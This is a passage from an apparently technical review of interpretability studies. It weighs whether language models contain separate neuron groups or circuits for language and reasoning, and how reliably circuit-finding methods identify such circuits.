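| Social reasoning | 9% | 77% |

GPT-2's reasoning scores are far below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The model usually chose the same answer for both prompts, such as "floats" for the rubber duck and the iron chain, so it got one right and one wrong rather than both wrong.

In GPT-2, tasks from the same domain still shared 2.67 times as many neurons as tasks from different domains, measured by the Jaccard index. To find out which domains this difference came from, the researchers repeated the test four times, leaving out one domain each time. Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between the average within-domain and cross-domain overlaps by the spread of the individual overlaps, was at least 0.68 in every large model.

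| Domain left out | Ratio of overlap within and across domains | Cohen's *d* | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.67 | 0.37 | 0.0003 |
| Language | 1.57 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Formal reasoning | 4.10 | 0.47 | 0.002 |
| Physical reasoning | 2.70 | 0.38 | 0.0002 |
| Social reasoning | 4.36 | 0.44 | 0.0001 |

Most of the effect disappeared without the language tasks. GPT-2 separated language from everything else but did not clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning. This is good evidence that the method doesn't produce the four groups automatically, since the prompts were the same and GPT-2 represents some of the meaning of words for objects and feelings.

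Han and colleagues' figures show a weaker effect in GPT-2 than in any large model, but not the order-of-magnitude difference they describe. GPT-2's *d* of 0.37 is more than half the large models' lowest value, and its ratio of 2.67 is not far below their lowest, 3.5. Some of the gap could be noise, because the top 0.1 per cent of GPT-2 Small's 36,864 MLP neurons is only about 37 neurons. One shared neuron more or less changes the overlap between two tasks by nearly 3 percentage points.

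It is also unclear whether GPT-2 is less modular or does the tasks too poorly for its modularity to be measured. If the model gives the same answer whether the object is a duck or a chain, swapping activations between those prompts will barely affect its choice. The top neurons would then be those with the largest of many tiny effects, and there would be little reason for the same neurons to rank highly in another physical task. A capable model could use one set of neurons for all reasoning, which would be a real absence of modularity, but GPT-2 can't provide evidence for or against that possibility.

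*Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025) reports that skill with grammar and word meaning stops improving at moderate model sizes, while factual knowledge keeps growing. A small model can thus be nearly as good as a large one at the language tasks and still lack most of what the other tasks require, which may help to explain why language comes first.

### What this implies for child-scale models

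Like GPT-2, child-scale models are much better at grammar than at anything else, so researchers should expect to find, at most, groups of neurons for grammar. Failing to find a reasoning module in such a model would not show that child-scale data prevents one from forming.

A high overlap between tasks the model can't do is equally hard to interpret. GIT scored near chance on EWoK, yet its top neurons for different EWoK domains were more than 70 per cent the same. In the six large models, the average Jaccard indices convert to an overlap of about 23 per cent for physical tasks and 16 per cent for social ones. GIT's overlap was therefore at least three times that of models that can reason. Neurons that respond to the shared format of the EWoK items could make up most of GIT's top neurons, whereas Han and colleagues largely cancelled such neurons out by comparing matched prompts.

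Grammar allows a better comparison, since both GIT and the large models have some ability there.

| Tasks compared | Shared top neurons | Share of the network in each list |
|---|---|---|
| Large models, all same-domain pairs | about 23% | 0.1% |
| Large models, all cross-domain pairs | about 6% | 0.1% |
| Large models, language tasks | about 18% | 0.1% |
| Large models, language and reasoning tasks | about 2% | 0.1% |
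| GIT, two most similar pairs of grammar subtasks | about 20% | 0.27%, assuming 12 layers |

Most pairs of GIT's grammar subtasks shared less than 20 per cent, so the average overlap in GIT may be somewhat below the 18 per cent for language tasks in the large models. But the large models' average includes three versions of determiner-noun agreement, which Klerings and colleagues combined into one subtask. The large models' lists are also less noisy, because every language task had at least 304 prompt pairs, while GIT's list for subject-verb agreement came from 34. These figures are not good evidence that child-scale training makes grammar more modular than ordinary training does.

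GPT-2 has about as many parameters as the BabyLM Strict baseline, but it is not a child-scale model because it was trained on several billion words of web text. The six large models have roughly 190 to 1,000 times as many parameters as GPT-2, were trained on far more text and have had instruction tuning. Any of these differences could explain why they group the reasoning tasks. To isolate the effect of data, researchers would have to train the same architecture on 100 million words and on a much larger corpus, then compare the two models on tasks both can do. They could isolate the effect of size with a family such as Pythia, whose models differ in size but were trained on the same text.

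### No clear trend with size

If size itself made models more modular, the trend should continue among the six large models. It doesn't.

| Model | Parameters | Jaccard within / across domains | Ratio | Accuracy lost within / across domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small | 24 billion | 11.1% / 3.2% | 3.5 | 23.5 / 3.8 points | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 12.4% / 2.6% | 4.8 | 24.0 / 2.1 | 11.4 |
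| OLMo-2 | 32 billion | 13.9% / 2.3% | 5.9 | 26.4 / 2.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1 | 70 billion | 11.7% / 3.3% | 3.5 | 18.2 / 2.8 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 14.2% / 3.5% | 4.1 | 25.8 / 2.3 | 11.2 |
| Mistral-Large | 123 billion | 12.5% / 2.9% | 4.3 | 23.1 / 2.7 | 8.5 |

OLMo-2 has the highest ratios, but it passed the accuracy threshold on only 35 of the 46 tasks, so its averages cover an easier set of tasks. Comparisons within a model family are fairer. The larger Qwen model has slightly lower ratios than the smaller one, while the larger Mistral model has higher ratios than the smaller one. Once a model can do the tasks, additional size seems to make little difference to its ratios.

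Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, report an effect of size in models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They called a neuron selective if one of four kinds of text accounted for more than 60 per cent of its activity, compared with 25 per cent for a neuron equally active on all four. About 1 per cent of neurons were selective for English, Spanish, Chinese or computer code. None of the 939,008 neurons in the three models was selective for an academic subject.

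Setting the top 2 per cent of neurons for a language to zero raised the model's loss on that language and barely affected its loss on the others. The average increase was 1.82 in the smallest model, 2.19 in the middle one and 3.37 in the largest, and Armstrong and colleagues attribute this trend to scale. But the three models come from different developers, and the largest model's average depends mostly on Chinese, where the loss rose by 8.58. Its average increase for English, Spanish and code was about 1.6, which is lower than the smallest model's average across all four languages.

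Armstrong and colleagues also argue that specialised neurons form only where the training text already divides into parts with different tokens. Chinese and English, for example, share few tokens, while biology and physics questions share most of theirs. Han and colleagues suggest instead that computations become separate because this keeps them from interfering with one another. A detective story, for instance, may require grammar, logic and an understanding of people's motives at once.

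The separation of physical from social reasoning favours the interference explanation, because both kinds of task use ordinary English. The academic-subject result is weaker evidence against it than it appears, because a neuron can be active on every subject and still affect the answer in only one, and activity levels wouldn't show this. When Armstrong and colleagues removed a subject's top neurons, accuracy on that subject fell more than accuracy on the others, by a factor of up to 2.4. They also found that removing the neurons for code lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by 16 to 24 points more than removing random neurons, which fits the finding that mathematics and code share neurons.

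Models with fewer than ten billion parameters can also have groups like these. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted the neurons of a 3-billion-parameter model into 10, 15 or 20 groups without specifying any tasks in advance. Groups for programming, mathematics and writing appeared each time.

### Formal and functional circuits

Hanna and colleagues found much less separation when they compared formal and functional tasks. They studied five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and no instruction tuning. The formal tasks were subject-verb agreement, pronoun gender, words such as "ever" that fit only certain contexts, naming a word's category, and forming plurals of invented words. The functional tasks included working out who received an object, tracking what is in a box, comparing years, and recalling capital cities.

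The circuits consisted of connections between attention heads and whole MLP blocks. If a model had one language module, the circuits for formal tasks should overlap heavily with one another and very little with those for other tasks.

| Circuits compared | Median Jaccard index | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
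| One formal and one functional task | 0.11 | 0.01 and 0.05, depending on the direction |

The overlap gives little sign of a language module, but even circuits for nearly identical tasks overlap only moderately. When the researchers rewrote the year-comparison task with prices or number sequences, the circuits had Jaccard indices of 0.25 to 0.31. A value of 0.15 is about half the overlap between different versions of one task.

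Cross-task faithfulness measures whether the circuit for one task can perform another. Researchers calculate it in the same way as ordinary faithfulness, except that they keep a different task's circuit intact.

Suppose the model's average logit difference on the pronoun task is 3.0 normally and −3.0 with everything replaced. If keeping only the subject-verb circuit raises it from −3.0 to −2.4, the cross-task faithfulness is 0.6/6.0, or 0.10. The subject-verb circuit would contribute to the pronoun task, but far too little for the model to choose the right pronoun. A value of about 0.10 is typical for a pair of formal tasks.

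The pattern across tasks is more convincing than these small values. When Hanna and colleagues clustered the tasks by which circuits could perform them, the five formal tasks formed a separate group. Clustering by circuit overlap had put word categories with the functional tasks and year comparison with the formal ones. The formal group also appeared when the researchers built circuits from whole components or from single dimensions of the components' outputs, which they call neurons but which are not MLP neurons. Those circuits typically contained between a fifth and two-fifths of the model, so they are far from compact modules.

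Hanna and colleagues conclude that models have a loose collection of mechanisms for formal tasks, and that each task uses a different selection of them. In one model, they also replaced the sentences in functional tasks with bare symbols, such as "1842 < 18" for comparing years, and the overlap between formal and functional circuits stayed low but above zero. This ruled out the need to read sentences as the explanation for the overlap.

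### Language units found with a neuroscience test

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) borrowed a procedure that neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas. They gave 18 models 240 sentences and 240 strings of invented words, then selected the 1 per cent of units (dimensions of the residual stream after each layer) that responded most strongly to the sentences compared with the strings. The selected units also responded more to sentences than to equations or computer code.

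The researchers ablated these units in 10 of the models. Average accuracy on BLiMP fell from 82.7 to 58.7 per cent, compared with 80.8 per cent after ablating random units. The ablation affected every model, including GPT-2 Large, which has fewer than a billion parameters. Its accuracy fell from 83.6 to 66.1 per cent. This agrees with the GPT-2 Small result that specialisation for language doesn't require a very large model.

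The results for reasoning were mixed. To find units for demanding mental work, the researchers compared unit activity on hard and easy sums, then tested the models on multiple-choice mathematics problems. Removing the selected units hurt performance more on harder problems, as expected, in only three of ten models. To find units for reasoning about beliefs, they compared activity on ten stories about people with false beliefs and ten about outdated photographs. Removing those units had the expected effect in four of ten models.

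Low ability could explain some of the failures but not all of them. Falcon-7B scored 24.8 per cent on the mathematics problems, where guessing would give 25, so it had no skill for the removal to damage. But Qwen2.5-7B scored 58.5 per cent, the highest of the models tested, and removing its selected units did no more damage than removing random ones. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that capable models always develop separate neurons for reasoning, unless the comparison between hard and easy sums selected the wrong units, which is quite possible because the test problems also included geometry, algebra and probability.

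### Where the three studies disagree

The choice of tasks can't explain much of the disagreement about language. All five formal tasks used by Hanna and colleagues have close counterparts among the eight language tasks used by Han and colleagues, who took two of them directly from the earlier study. Yet in Han and colleagues' study, language tasks overlapped with one another 9.9 times as much as with reasoning tasks, while in Hanna and colleagues' study, formal tasks overlapped with one another only about 1.4 times as much as with functional ones. The three determiner-noun tasks raise the 9.9 figure, but not by enough to explain the difference. If the three pairs they form had a Jaccard index of 40 per cent, the other 25 pairs of language tasks would still average 6.3 per cent, compared with 1.0 per cent between language and reasoning tasks.

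The size of the units is a more likely cause. Hanna and colleagues found that every circuit included every MLP block, so two tasks can use completely different neurons in a block and still appear to share it. Li and Subramani's ablations support this explanation, because they were far more specific for neurons than for heads and blocks in the same models. The length of the lists also matters, because a circuit that must keep 85 per cent of the model's performance has to include many moderately important parts, which are the parts that tasks tend to share. The two studies have no model in common, though, so the larger models could also actually be more modular.

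The choice of tasks matters for reasoning. Hanna and colleagues put all the functional tasks in one category, while Han and colleagues divided theirs into three. The low overlap between functional circuits is what we would expect if a model had several reasoning modules. The circuits for three tasks that involve keeping track of people or objects overlapped more than most, with an average Jaccard index of 0.27.

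Studies disagree most sharply about what happens when a model's language neurons are removed. AlKhamissi and colleagues say that removing their language units leaves a model unable to do any task presented in words, while Han and colleagues removed the top neurons for language tasks and found reasoning almost unaffected. But the two studies removed very different units. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared sentences to invented words, which can pick out any unit that helps with reading real text, and every verbal task requires such reading. The neurons Han and colleagues found by comparing "these" to "this" carry one grammatical distinction, which a model doesn't need for subtraction.

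The first kind of comparison may also select units for the wrong reason. Hanna and colleagues point out that some units have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. Such units are likely to show large differences between any two sets of text, and setting them to zero can disable a model regardless of their function. Removing random units is a poor control because a random sample will usually miss most of these outliers. A better control would remove units with equally large activations but no preference for sentences.

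## Why one task can yield several different circuits

Comparisons between tasks rely on each task having one set of important neurons in a given model, and on the scoring method finding it. Several studies from 2026 checked this by searching the same model for the same task's circuit more than once. The searches often returned different circuits, sometimes with little in common, even when each circuit could do the task. Low overlap between two tasks' circuits is therefore evidence of different mechanisms only if it is clearly lower than the overlap between circuits from repeated searches for each task. Klerings and colleagues did not report the overlap between repeated searches for their child-scale model, and it could be very low for their smallest grammar subtask.

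### Effects that differ from prompt to prompt

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample. A researcher wants to know how much a component matters for all prompts of a certain kind, but can only average its effect over the prompts in one dataset. That average is reliable if the effect is similar from prompt to prompt or if the dataset is large.

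One study measured how much the effect of each connection between components in GPT-2 Small varied across prompts, on the Mary-and-John task and a year-comparison task. With exact activation patching, the standard deviation of a connection's effect was often about half its mean. With attribution patching, which estimates the effect from gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Exact patching removes the error of the gradient estimate, but the rest of the variation remains because the model relies on a connection more for some prompts than for others.

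Suppose two neurons have true average effects of 0.10 and 0.09, and each effect varies across prompts with a standard deviation of half its mean. Exact patching would then rank the weaker neuron above the stronger one in 19 per cent of 34-prompt samples. If the standard deviation equals the mean, as it might with attribution patching, this error rate rises to 33 per cent. With 1,710 prompts, the error would almost never occur with exact patching, and would occur in about one in a thousand samples with the noisier scores. A large dataset therefore improves the ranking more than an exact method does.

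### Circuits that change with the data and the settings

A circuit includes only the connections that score above a cut-off, so a small change in a connection's score can add it to the circuit or remove it. To see how much this matters, Méloux and colleagues made 100 new datasets, each the same size as the original, by drawing prompts from it at random with replacement, so that some prompts appeared more than once and others not at all. They searched for a circuit in each one. They also repeated the search on new datasets from the same source and on paraphrased prompts. The figures below are averages for GPT-2 Small and two versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

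| What changed | Jaccard index between circuits | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled prompts | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| New datasets | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.56 share 72 per cent of their connections. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8, or 89 per cent shared, as the minimum for calling a circuit stable under resampling. They infer from the table that the general mechanism is more stable than the individual connections. This inference is hard to judge, because a new dataset should vary about as much as a resampled one of the same size, and the paraphrase row leaves out subject-verb agreement.

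The researchers also compared seven combinations of settings on the instruction-tuned Llama model, varying the scoring method, averaging method and replacement value. On the Mary-and-John task, one combination gave a circuit whose Jaccard similarity to the median circuit was only 0.07. But the circuits for this task had 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on at least 69 per cent of prompts, and there is little reason to expect circuits that fail at a task to resemble one another. The year-comparison results are more worrying because six of the seven circuits disagreed with the model on only about 20 per cent of prompts, yet their similarity to the median circuit ranged from 0.09 to 1.

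More data would reduce the part of this instability that comes from sampling. It would not help if the model contains several circuits that do the task about equally well, because then there is no single correct circuit to find.

### Two interchangeable sets of neurons

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that one task normally yields several circuits. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so different selections of components can produce nearly the same total, and the number of possible selections is enormous.

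The formal version of the argument makes three assumptions. The first is that removing a component only subtracts its contribution from the sum, which ignores the layers that rescale activations. The second is that, for the prompts being studied, the contributions affect the final logits roughly linearly. The third is that the full model gives its top answer a higher logit than any other by some margin, and that removing components shifts every logit by less than half that margin, so the top answer stays the same.

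A network with six neurons shows how one task can yield several different circuits. When the subject is plural, each neuron adds 1 to the logit difference between "are" and "is". Without the six neurons, the difference is −1.

| Neurons kept | Logit difference | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 5 | are |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2 | are |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 2 | are |
| None | −1 | is |

Suppose six neurons are equally important for a task, and any three of them are enough for the right answer. There are then 20 possible circuits, and some pairs, such as neurons 1 to 3 and neurons 4 to 6, have no neurons in common. If a researcher ranks the neurons on two samples of prompts and keeps the top three each time, chance decides which three are kept. The two lists will share 1.5 neurons on average, and one time in 20 they will share none. The same would happen if the researcher compared two kinds of grammatical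 agreement that both used all six neurons.

Whether a set counts as a circuit also depends on how success is measured. In the example, each set of three gets every answer right but has a faithfulness of only 50 per cent, since it restores 3 of the 6 points between −1 and 5. If contributions strictly add up, two sets with no members in common can both keep the full logit difference only if the rest of the network cancels out one set's contribution. Chen and colleagues measure accuracy, which makes it easier for several circuits to qualify.

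Their main theorem assumes that two matching sets exist. A separate counting argument shows that they must exist when there are many more sets than distinguishable totals. The proof treats GPT-2 Small as having 156 removable components (12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block), so there are at most 2¹⁵⁶ sets. But its upper limit on the number of distinguishable totals at least doubles with every prompt, so from 156 prompts onwards, counting alone can't guarantee a match. Two matching sets could also both give wrong answers, and only the third assumption rules this out. The theorem explains how several circuits could exist, but the evidence that real models have them comes from experiments.

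### Nearly separate circuits for one task

Chen and colleagues gave every connection in GPT-2 Small a switch that set the connection's contribution to zero when off. They trained the switches to keep as few connections as possible while preserving the model's answers. They then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first circuit.

On the Mary-and-John task, the two circuits contained 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections, and both were right every time. They shared 96 connections (a Jaccard index of 4.1 per cent), while two random circuits of those sizes would share about 46. On grammar items from BLiMP, pairs of circuits had Jaccard indices between 5.1 and 7.5 per cent, and the circuits' accuracies were between 91 and 100 per cent.

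The penalty accounts for much of this separation. When the researchers left it out and changed only the random starting point, the index was 18.5 per cent for the Mary-and-John task and between 20 and 26 per cent for the grammar items. For two circuits of equal size, 20 to 26 per cent means sharing roughly a third to two-fifths of their connections. The results without the penalty are more relevant to studies of neuron overlap, which don't penalise shared neurons. Even then, two ordinary searches for the same grammar task can find circuits that differ in most of their connections.

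The circuits differ much less in their components than in their connections. The two Mary-and-John circuits shared 64 per cent of their attention heads and MLP blocks but only 4.1 per cent of their connections. Each MLP block counts as one component here, so the experiment doesn't show whether the circuits use the same neurons within a block.

Chen and colleagues also doubt that the circuits have a common core. The circuits from 20 searches with the penalty used 7,382 different connections in total, and only 11 of these appeared in every circuit. But an average circuit contained less than 3 per cent of the model's connections, so 20 random circuits would almost certainly share no connections. The 11 shared connections alone gave more than 90 per cent accuracy, and three of them gave 86.7 per cent.

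Removing any one of those three connections from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31 per cent. Removing all three from the circuits already found lowered those circuits' average accuracy to 52 per cent. When the researchers excluded the three from new searches, no circuit scored above 80 per cent. They found good circuits without the three only after splitting the task by the order in which the names appear. The circuits seem to share a small core with some redundancy inside it, at least when the task includes both name orders.

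Earlier work had found another kind of redundancy. GPT-2 Small has backup attention heads that do little until the main ones are ablated, and in the hydra effect a later layer compensates for the loss of an earlier one. Such backups make the ablated components look less necessary than they normally are. Chen and colleagues say their alternative circuits differ from these backups because they are active during ordinary operation. However, their figures suggest that the alternatives are not independent. With the first Mary-and-John circuit removed, the model scored 46 per cent, although 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained. The second circuit works alone, but it either needs the 96 connections it shares with the first or suffers interference from the rest of the network.

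### When only the words differ

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the task the same and varied how common its words were in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. The model reads five words and a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again, and must produce the target. The researchers built three datasets for each of four bands of word frequency and three for a mixture. They searched for a circuit on each dataset in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits. Their method removes connections one at a time and makes a removal permanent only if it barely changes the output.

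Circuits from different word-frequency bands looked different, especially in the larger models. To test whether they worked differently, the researchers started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those found in only one. In the largest model, the added connections raised accuracy by 75.6 points on the condition they came from and by 73.3 points, or 97 per cent as much, on the others. Connections that seemed specialised for rare words therefore helped almost as much with common ones.

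| Model | Jaccard index, same band | Jaccard index, different bands | Benefit carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 | 93% |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |

In Pythia-1.4b, nearly all of the apparent specialisation between bands comes from the search and the sampling of prompts. Circuits from different bands have an index of 0.366, which on its own would suggest separate mechanisms, but two circuits from the same band have an index of only 0.385. The small gap between same-band and different-band circuits is statistically reliable in every model, so word frequency does influence which connections the search keeps.

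These results also suggest that a task does have a stable core. The connections found in all five conditions kept only 14 per cent of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-1.4b. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept every connection found in at least three conditions, they recovered at least 99 per cent of the missing accuracy in all models but the smallest. Requiring a connection to appear in all five conditions discards any that a single search replaced with an equivalent, while requiring only three keeps most of them. The researchers therefore recommend running several searches per task and testing each circuit on the other conditions before concluding that the mechanisms differ. They do not claim that the model contains several independent pathways, and a single redundant pathway that can be pruned in many ways would produce the same results.

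Subject-verb agreement showed the same pattern. In Pythia-410m, circuits from different frequency bands resembled each other more than circuits from the same band did (0.69 against 0.63). Across the five models, 94 to 99 per cent of the benefit carried over.

To check that their test could detect two mechanisms where two existed, the researchers also trained small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on the first token, the model had to copy an answer from the prompt or recall one from a memorised table. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention and recall on the MLP blocks. Circuits for the same rule had a Jaccard index of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. Low overlap can therefore reflect a real difference in mechanism, and checking whether connections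 transfer can distinguish this from low overlap between circuits that share a mechanism.

### High overlap without the same function

A circuit can also overlap heavily with a known circuit without being faithful. Hanna and colleagues found a Mary-and-John circuit that had at least 90 per cent of the known components but zero faithfulness. Their year-comparison circuit, chosen by the same criterion, had a faithfulness of 51 per cent.

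The effect of leaving a component out of a circuit depends on how the components are arranged. If ten components pass a signal along a chain, a circuit with nine of them overlaps with the full chain by 90 per cent but transmits nothing. If the ten work in parallel and each supplies a tenth of the signal, leaving one out removes only 10 per cent of the signal. Neurons within one MLP block work in parallel, so a list of top neurons is less sensitive to omissions than a circuit made of connections. But subject-verb agreement also involves a sequence, from neurons at the noun through an attention head to neurons at the verb, so a list that omits one stage could overlap heavily with the right one and still fail.

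Hanna and colleagues compared agreement circuits found by different methods. At around 250 connections, the circuit from ordinary attribution patching overlapped more with the activation-patching circuit than the integrated-gradients circuit did, but it was much less faithful. The attribution-patching circuit probably lacked the connection from the input to the first MLP block, which most of the later computation depends on.

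Rai and colleagues showed that overlap is also a poor predictor of whether a circuit will work on a variant of its task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, for example by adding a third person to the Mary-and-John sentences, and tested 136 pairs of circuits across three models.

| Result of exchanging the two circuits | Pairs | Median Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Each works on the other's variant | 43 | 0.54 |
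| Only one works on the other's variant | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither works on the other's variant | 7 | 0.45 |

Fully interchangeable pairs overlapped no more than pairs that worked in only one direction. These results also qualify those of Bayat Makou and colleagues, because some variants of a task do seem to need different circuits. In one model, a circuit for recalling the first of several listed objects had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that variant but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

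A single circuit can also combine two mechanisms. When Rai and colleagues searched for a circuit using an equal mixture of arithmetic and object-recall prompts, the one they found had a faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on object recall. The circuit for arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on object recall. The same mixing could occur in a broad grammar subtask such as BLiMP's anaphor agreement. Its items test both gender ("herself" or "himself") and number ("herself" or "themselves"), so one list of top neurons could include some for gender and others for number.

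### A baseline from two halves of one task

Comparing the top 100 neurons from two random halves of a subtask's items would show how much of the low overlap in the child-scale model comes from noise. Averaging the overlap between halves over many random splits would give the subtask's overlap with itself.

A simple model shows what to expect. Let *τ* be the standard deviation of the neurons' true average effects, and let *σ* be the standard deviation of one neuron's effect from item to item. A score averaged over *n* items then has an error variance of *σ*²/*n*, and scores from two separate samples of *n* items have a correlation of

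*r*(*n*) = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²/*n*)

Suppose *τ* is 0.05 and *σ* is 0.3, both invented values. Subject-verb agreement has 34 items, so each half has 17 and the correlation between the halves is 0.32. Determiner-noun agreement has 1,710 items, so each half has 855 and the correlation is 0.96.

Two halves understate the reliability of the full list, which uses twice as many items. The Spearman-Brown formula, a standard correction from psychological testing, adjusts for this:

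*r*(full) = 2*r*(half) / (1 + *r*(half))

The neuron scores have an estimated reliability of 0.49 for subject-verb agreement and 0.98 for determiner-noun agreement. If every neuron had exactly the same true effect on both subtasks, the measured scores would have a correlation of √(0.49 × 0.98), or 0.69. If true effects and measurement errors follow normal distributions, the expected number of shared neurons can be calculated from the correlation.

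| Lists compared | Items behind each list | Correlation of scores | Expected neurons shared, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two halves of subject-verb agreement | 17 and 17 | 0.32 | 3 |
| Two halves of determiner-noun agreement | 855 and 855 | 0.96 | 66 |
| Subject-verb and determiner-noun agreement, if their true effects are identical | 34 and 1,710 | 0.69 | 19 |

In this example, two subtasks that used exactly the same neurons to the same degree would share only 19 of their top 100. Klerings and colleagues found an overlap of about 20 per cent for the two most similar pairs of grammar subtasks. The close match is partly coincidence, because the example's values are invented, but the example shows that an overlap of 20 per cent involving the smallest subtask could be as high as the data allow.

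By the same reasoning, low overlaps between large subtasks are more informative. With the same values of *τ* and *σ*, anaphor agreement (688 items) and binding (1,056 items) would share about 66 neurons if their true effects were identical. An overlap of 20 or less would be good evidence that their most important neurons differ.

Real scores are unlikely to be normally distributed. If a few neurons have very large effects, they will appear in both lists even with 17 items per half, and the baseline for subject-verb agreement will be higher than 3. To match the sample sizes without these assumptions, a researcher can draw 34 determiner-noun items at random, rank the neurons on those, and compare the list with one from the remaining 1,676 items. If these two lists share about as many neurons as the lists for subject-verb and determiner-noun agreement do, the overlap between the subtasks is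 not evidence that they use separate neurons.

Results from larger models suggest that noise doesn't always dominate the ranking of units. In the models that Kryvosheieva and colleagues studied, the top units for two halves of a set of BLiMP items of the same type overlapped far more than the top units for two kinds of agreement. Those rankings were based on differences in activation, though, and attribution scores may be less stable.

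High overlap between halves would show that a list is repeatable, but another set of neurons might be able to do the same job. In the network with six neurons, suppose neurons 1 to 3 each contributed 1.1 instead of 1. With enough prompts, those three would rank highest in every sample and both halves would give the same list, although neurons 4 to 6 could still produce the right answer without them. To find the second set, a researcher would have to exclude neurons 1 to 3 and search again.

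## Whether separate neurons mean separate computations

Even if repeated searches always found the same top neurons for each task, and those neurons differed between two tasks, the network might still be doing the same computation for both. It could have learned one rule twice, for two kinds of prompt. Two tasks can also share most of their neurons while the network handles them independently, because a computation can use a pattern of activity across many neurons instead of its own group of neurons. Either possibility would change how to interpret the neuron overlaps in child-scale models.

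### Skills and test formats

Klerings and colleagues distinguish modules that provide a general ability, such as recognising a plural subject, from modules that handle one format of test item. They report that most of what they found was tied to formats, which greatly qualifies the claim that child-scale models are highly modular. The models were not trained on the benchmarks' formats, so a format module must consist of neurons that respond to ordinary features of text that the items share, such as the line breaks and repeated sentence in every EWoK prompt.

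They offer two explanations for the low overlap between similar tasks. The model may use few of the same features for these tasks, or it may have learned a separate version of the same feature for each kind of text. To distinguish between these explanations, they suggest changing the format of the tasks, for example by paraphrasing every item, and checking whether the top neurons change. They did not run this test.

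A change in the neurons would be hard to interpret by itself, because even two samples of items with the same wording give somewhat different lists of neurons. A better design would test each of two skills in the same two formats.

| Lists compared | If neurons follow the skill | If neurons follow the format |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement in two formats | High overlap | Low overlap |
| Agreement and world knowledge in one format | Low overlap | High overlap |

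The BabyLM benchmarks don't provide the data needed for this table because they test each skill in only one format. Han and colleagues' comparison of prompts only partly ruled out such effects in large models. The agreement circuit that Yao and colleagues found in Pythia passed a test of this kind, since it also worked on sentences from Wikipedia. Nobody appears to have run such a test on a child-scale model.

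### One function learned twice

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) gave an early demonstration that networks learn the same skill more than once. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, they asked whether a network uses different parts for different functions, and whether it reuses the same part when a function comes up again. They froze a trained network and gave every weight an on-off switch, then trained the switches on one subtask, with a penalty for each weight left on. The weights that stayed on were the module for that subtask.

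They chose weights over neurons because two computations can pass through the same neuron and use different weights on the way in and out. On this view, a neuron often does little more than pass signals along.

To test whether networks reuse weights for identical arithmetic, the researchers trained them to add two pairs of numbers, *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. Each pair had its own input and output units. After finding the weights used for one sum, the researchers switched them off and tested both sums. Random guessing would be correct 1 per cent of the time.

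| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy on *a* + *b* | Accuracy on *c* + *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | Those for *a* + *b* | 20% | 94% |
| Feed-forward | Those for *c* + *d* | 92% | 21% |
| LSTM, which processes its input in steps | Those for *a* + *b* | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM | Those for *c* + *d* | 99% | 2% |

This is a nearly perfect double dissociation between two copies of addition. A double dissociation therefore shows that a network can lose either task and keep the other, but not that it does the two tasks differently. Exchanging the components tests that more directly. Nikankin and colleagues put parts of a picture circuit into a text circuit, and the text circuit still worked.

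Csordás and colleagues also trained networks to add or multiply the same two numbers, this time with shared input and output units. The two operations shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the middle. Some of the low overlap arose because multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. Across the two experiments, weight sharing depended more on which input and output units the network used than on how similar the operations were.

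They suspect the difficulty is moving information. To reuse one adder, a network has to bring both pairs of numbers to it in the same form and send each sum to the right place, but ordinary weights tend to change the numbers as they move them. A transformer has less of this problem because it applies the same weights at every position in the text and uses attention to move information between positions. The same neurons can therefore handle agreement for a verb anywhere in the sentence.

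Transformers may still learn separate solutions for particular combinations of words. Csordás and colleagues trained an LSTM and a transformer to turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of moves. They then searched for the weights needed for a set of commands in which "jump" never appeared with other words. With only those weights, the networks did badly on the missing combinations, although the full networks had learned them. The researchers conclude that the networks had weights for specific combinations and no general rule. But a general rule may have existed, and the search may have removed the weights connecting "jump" to it because they weren't needed for the selected commands.

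### The cost and benefit of separation

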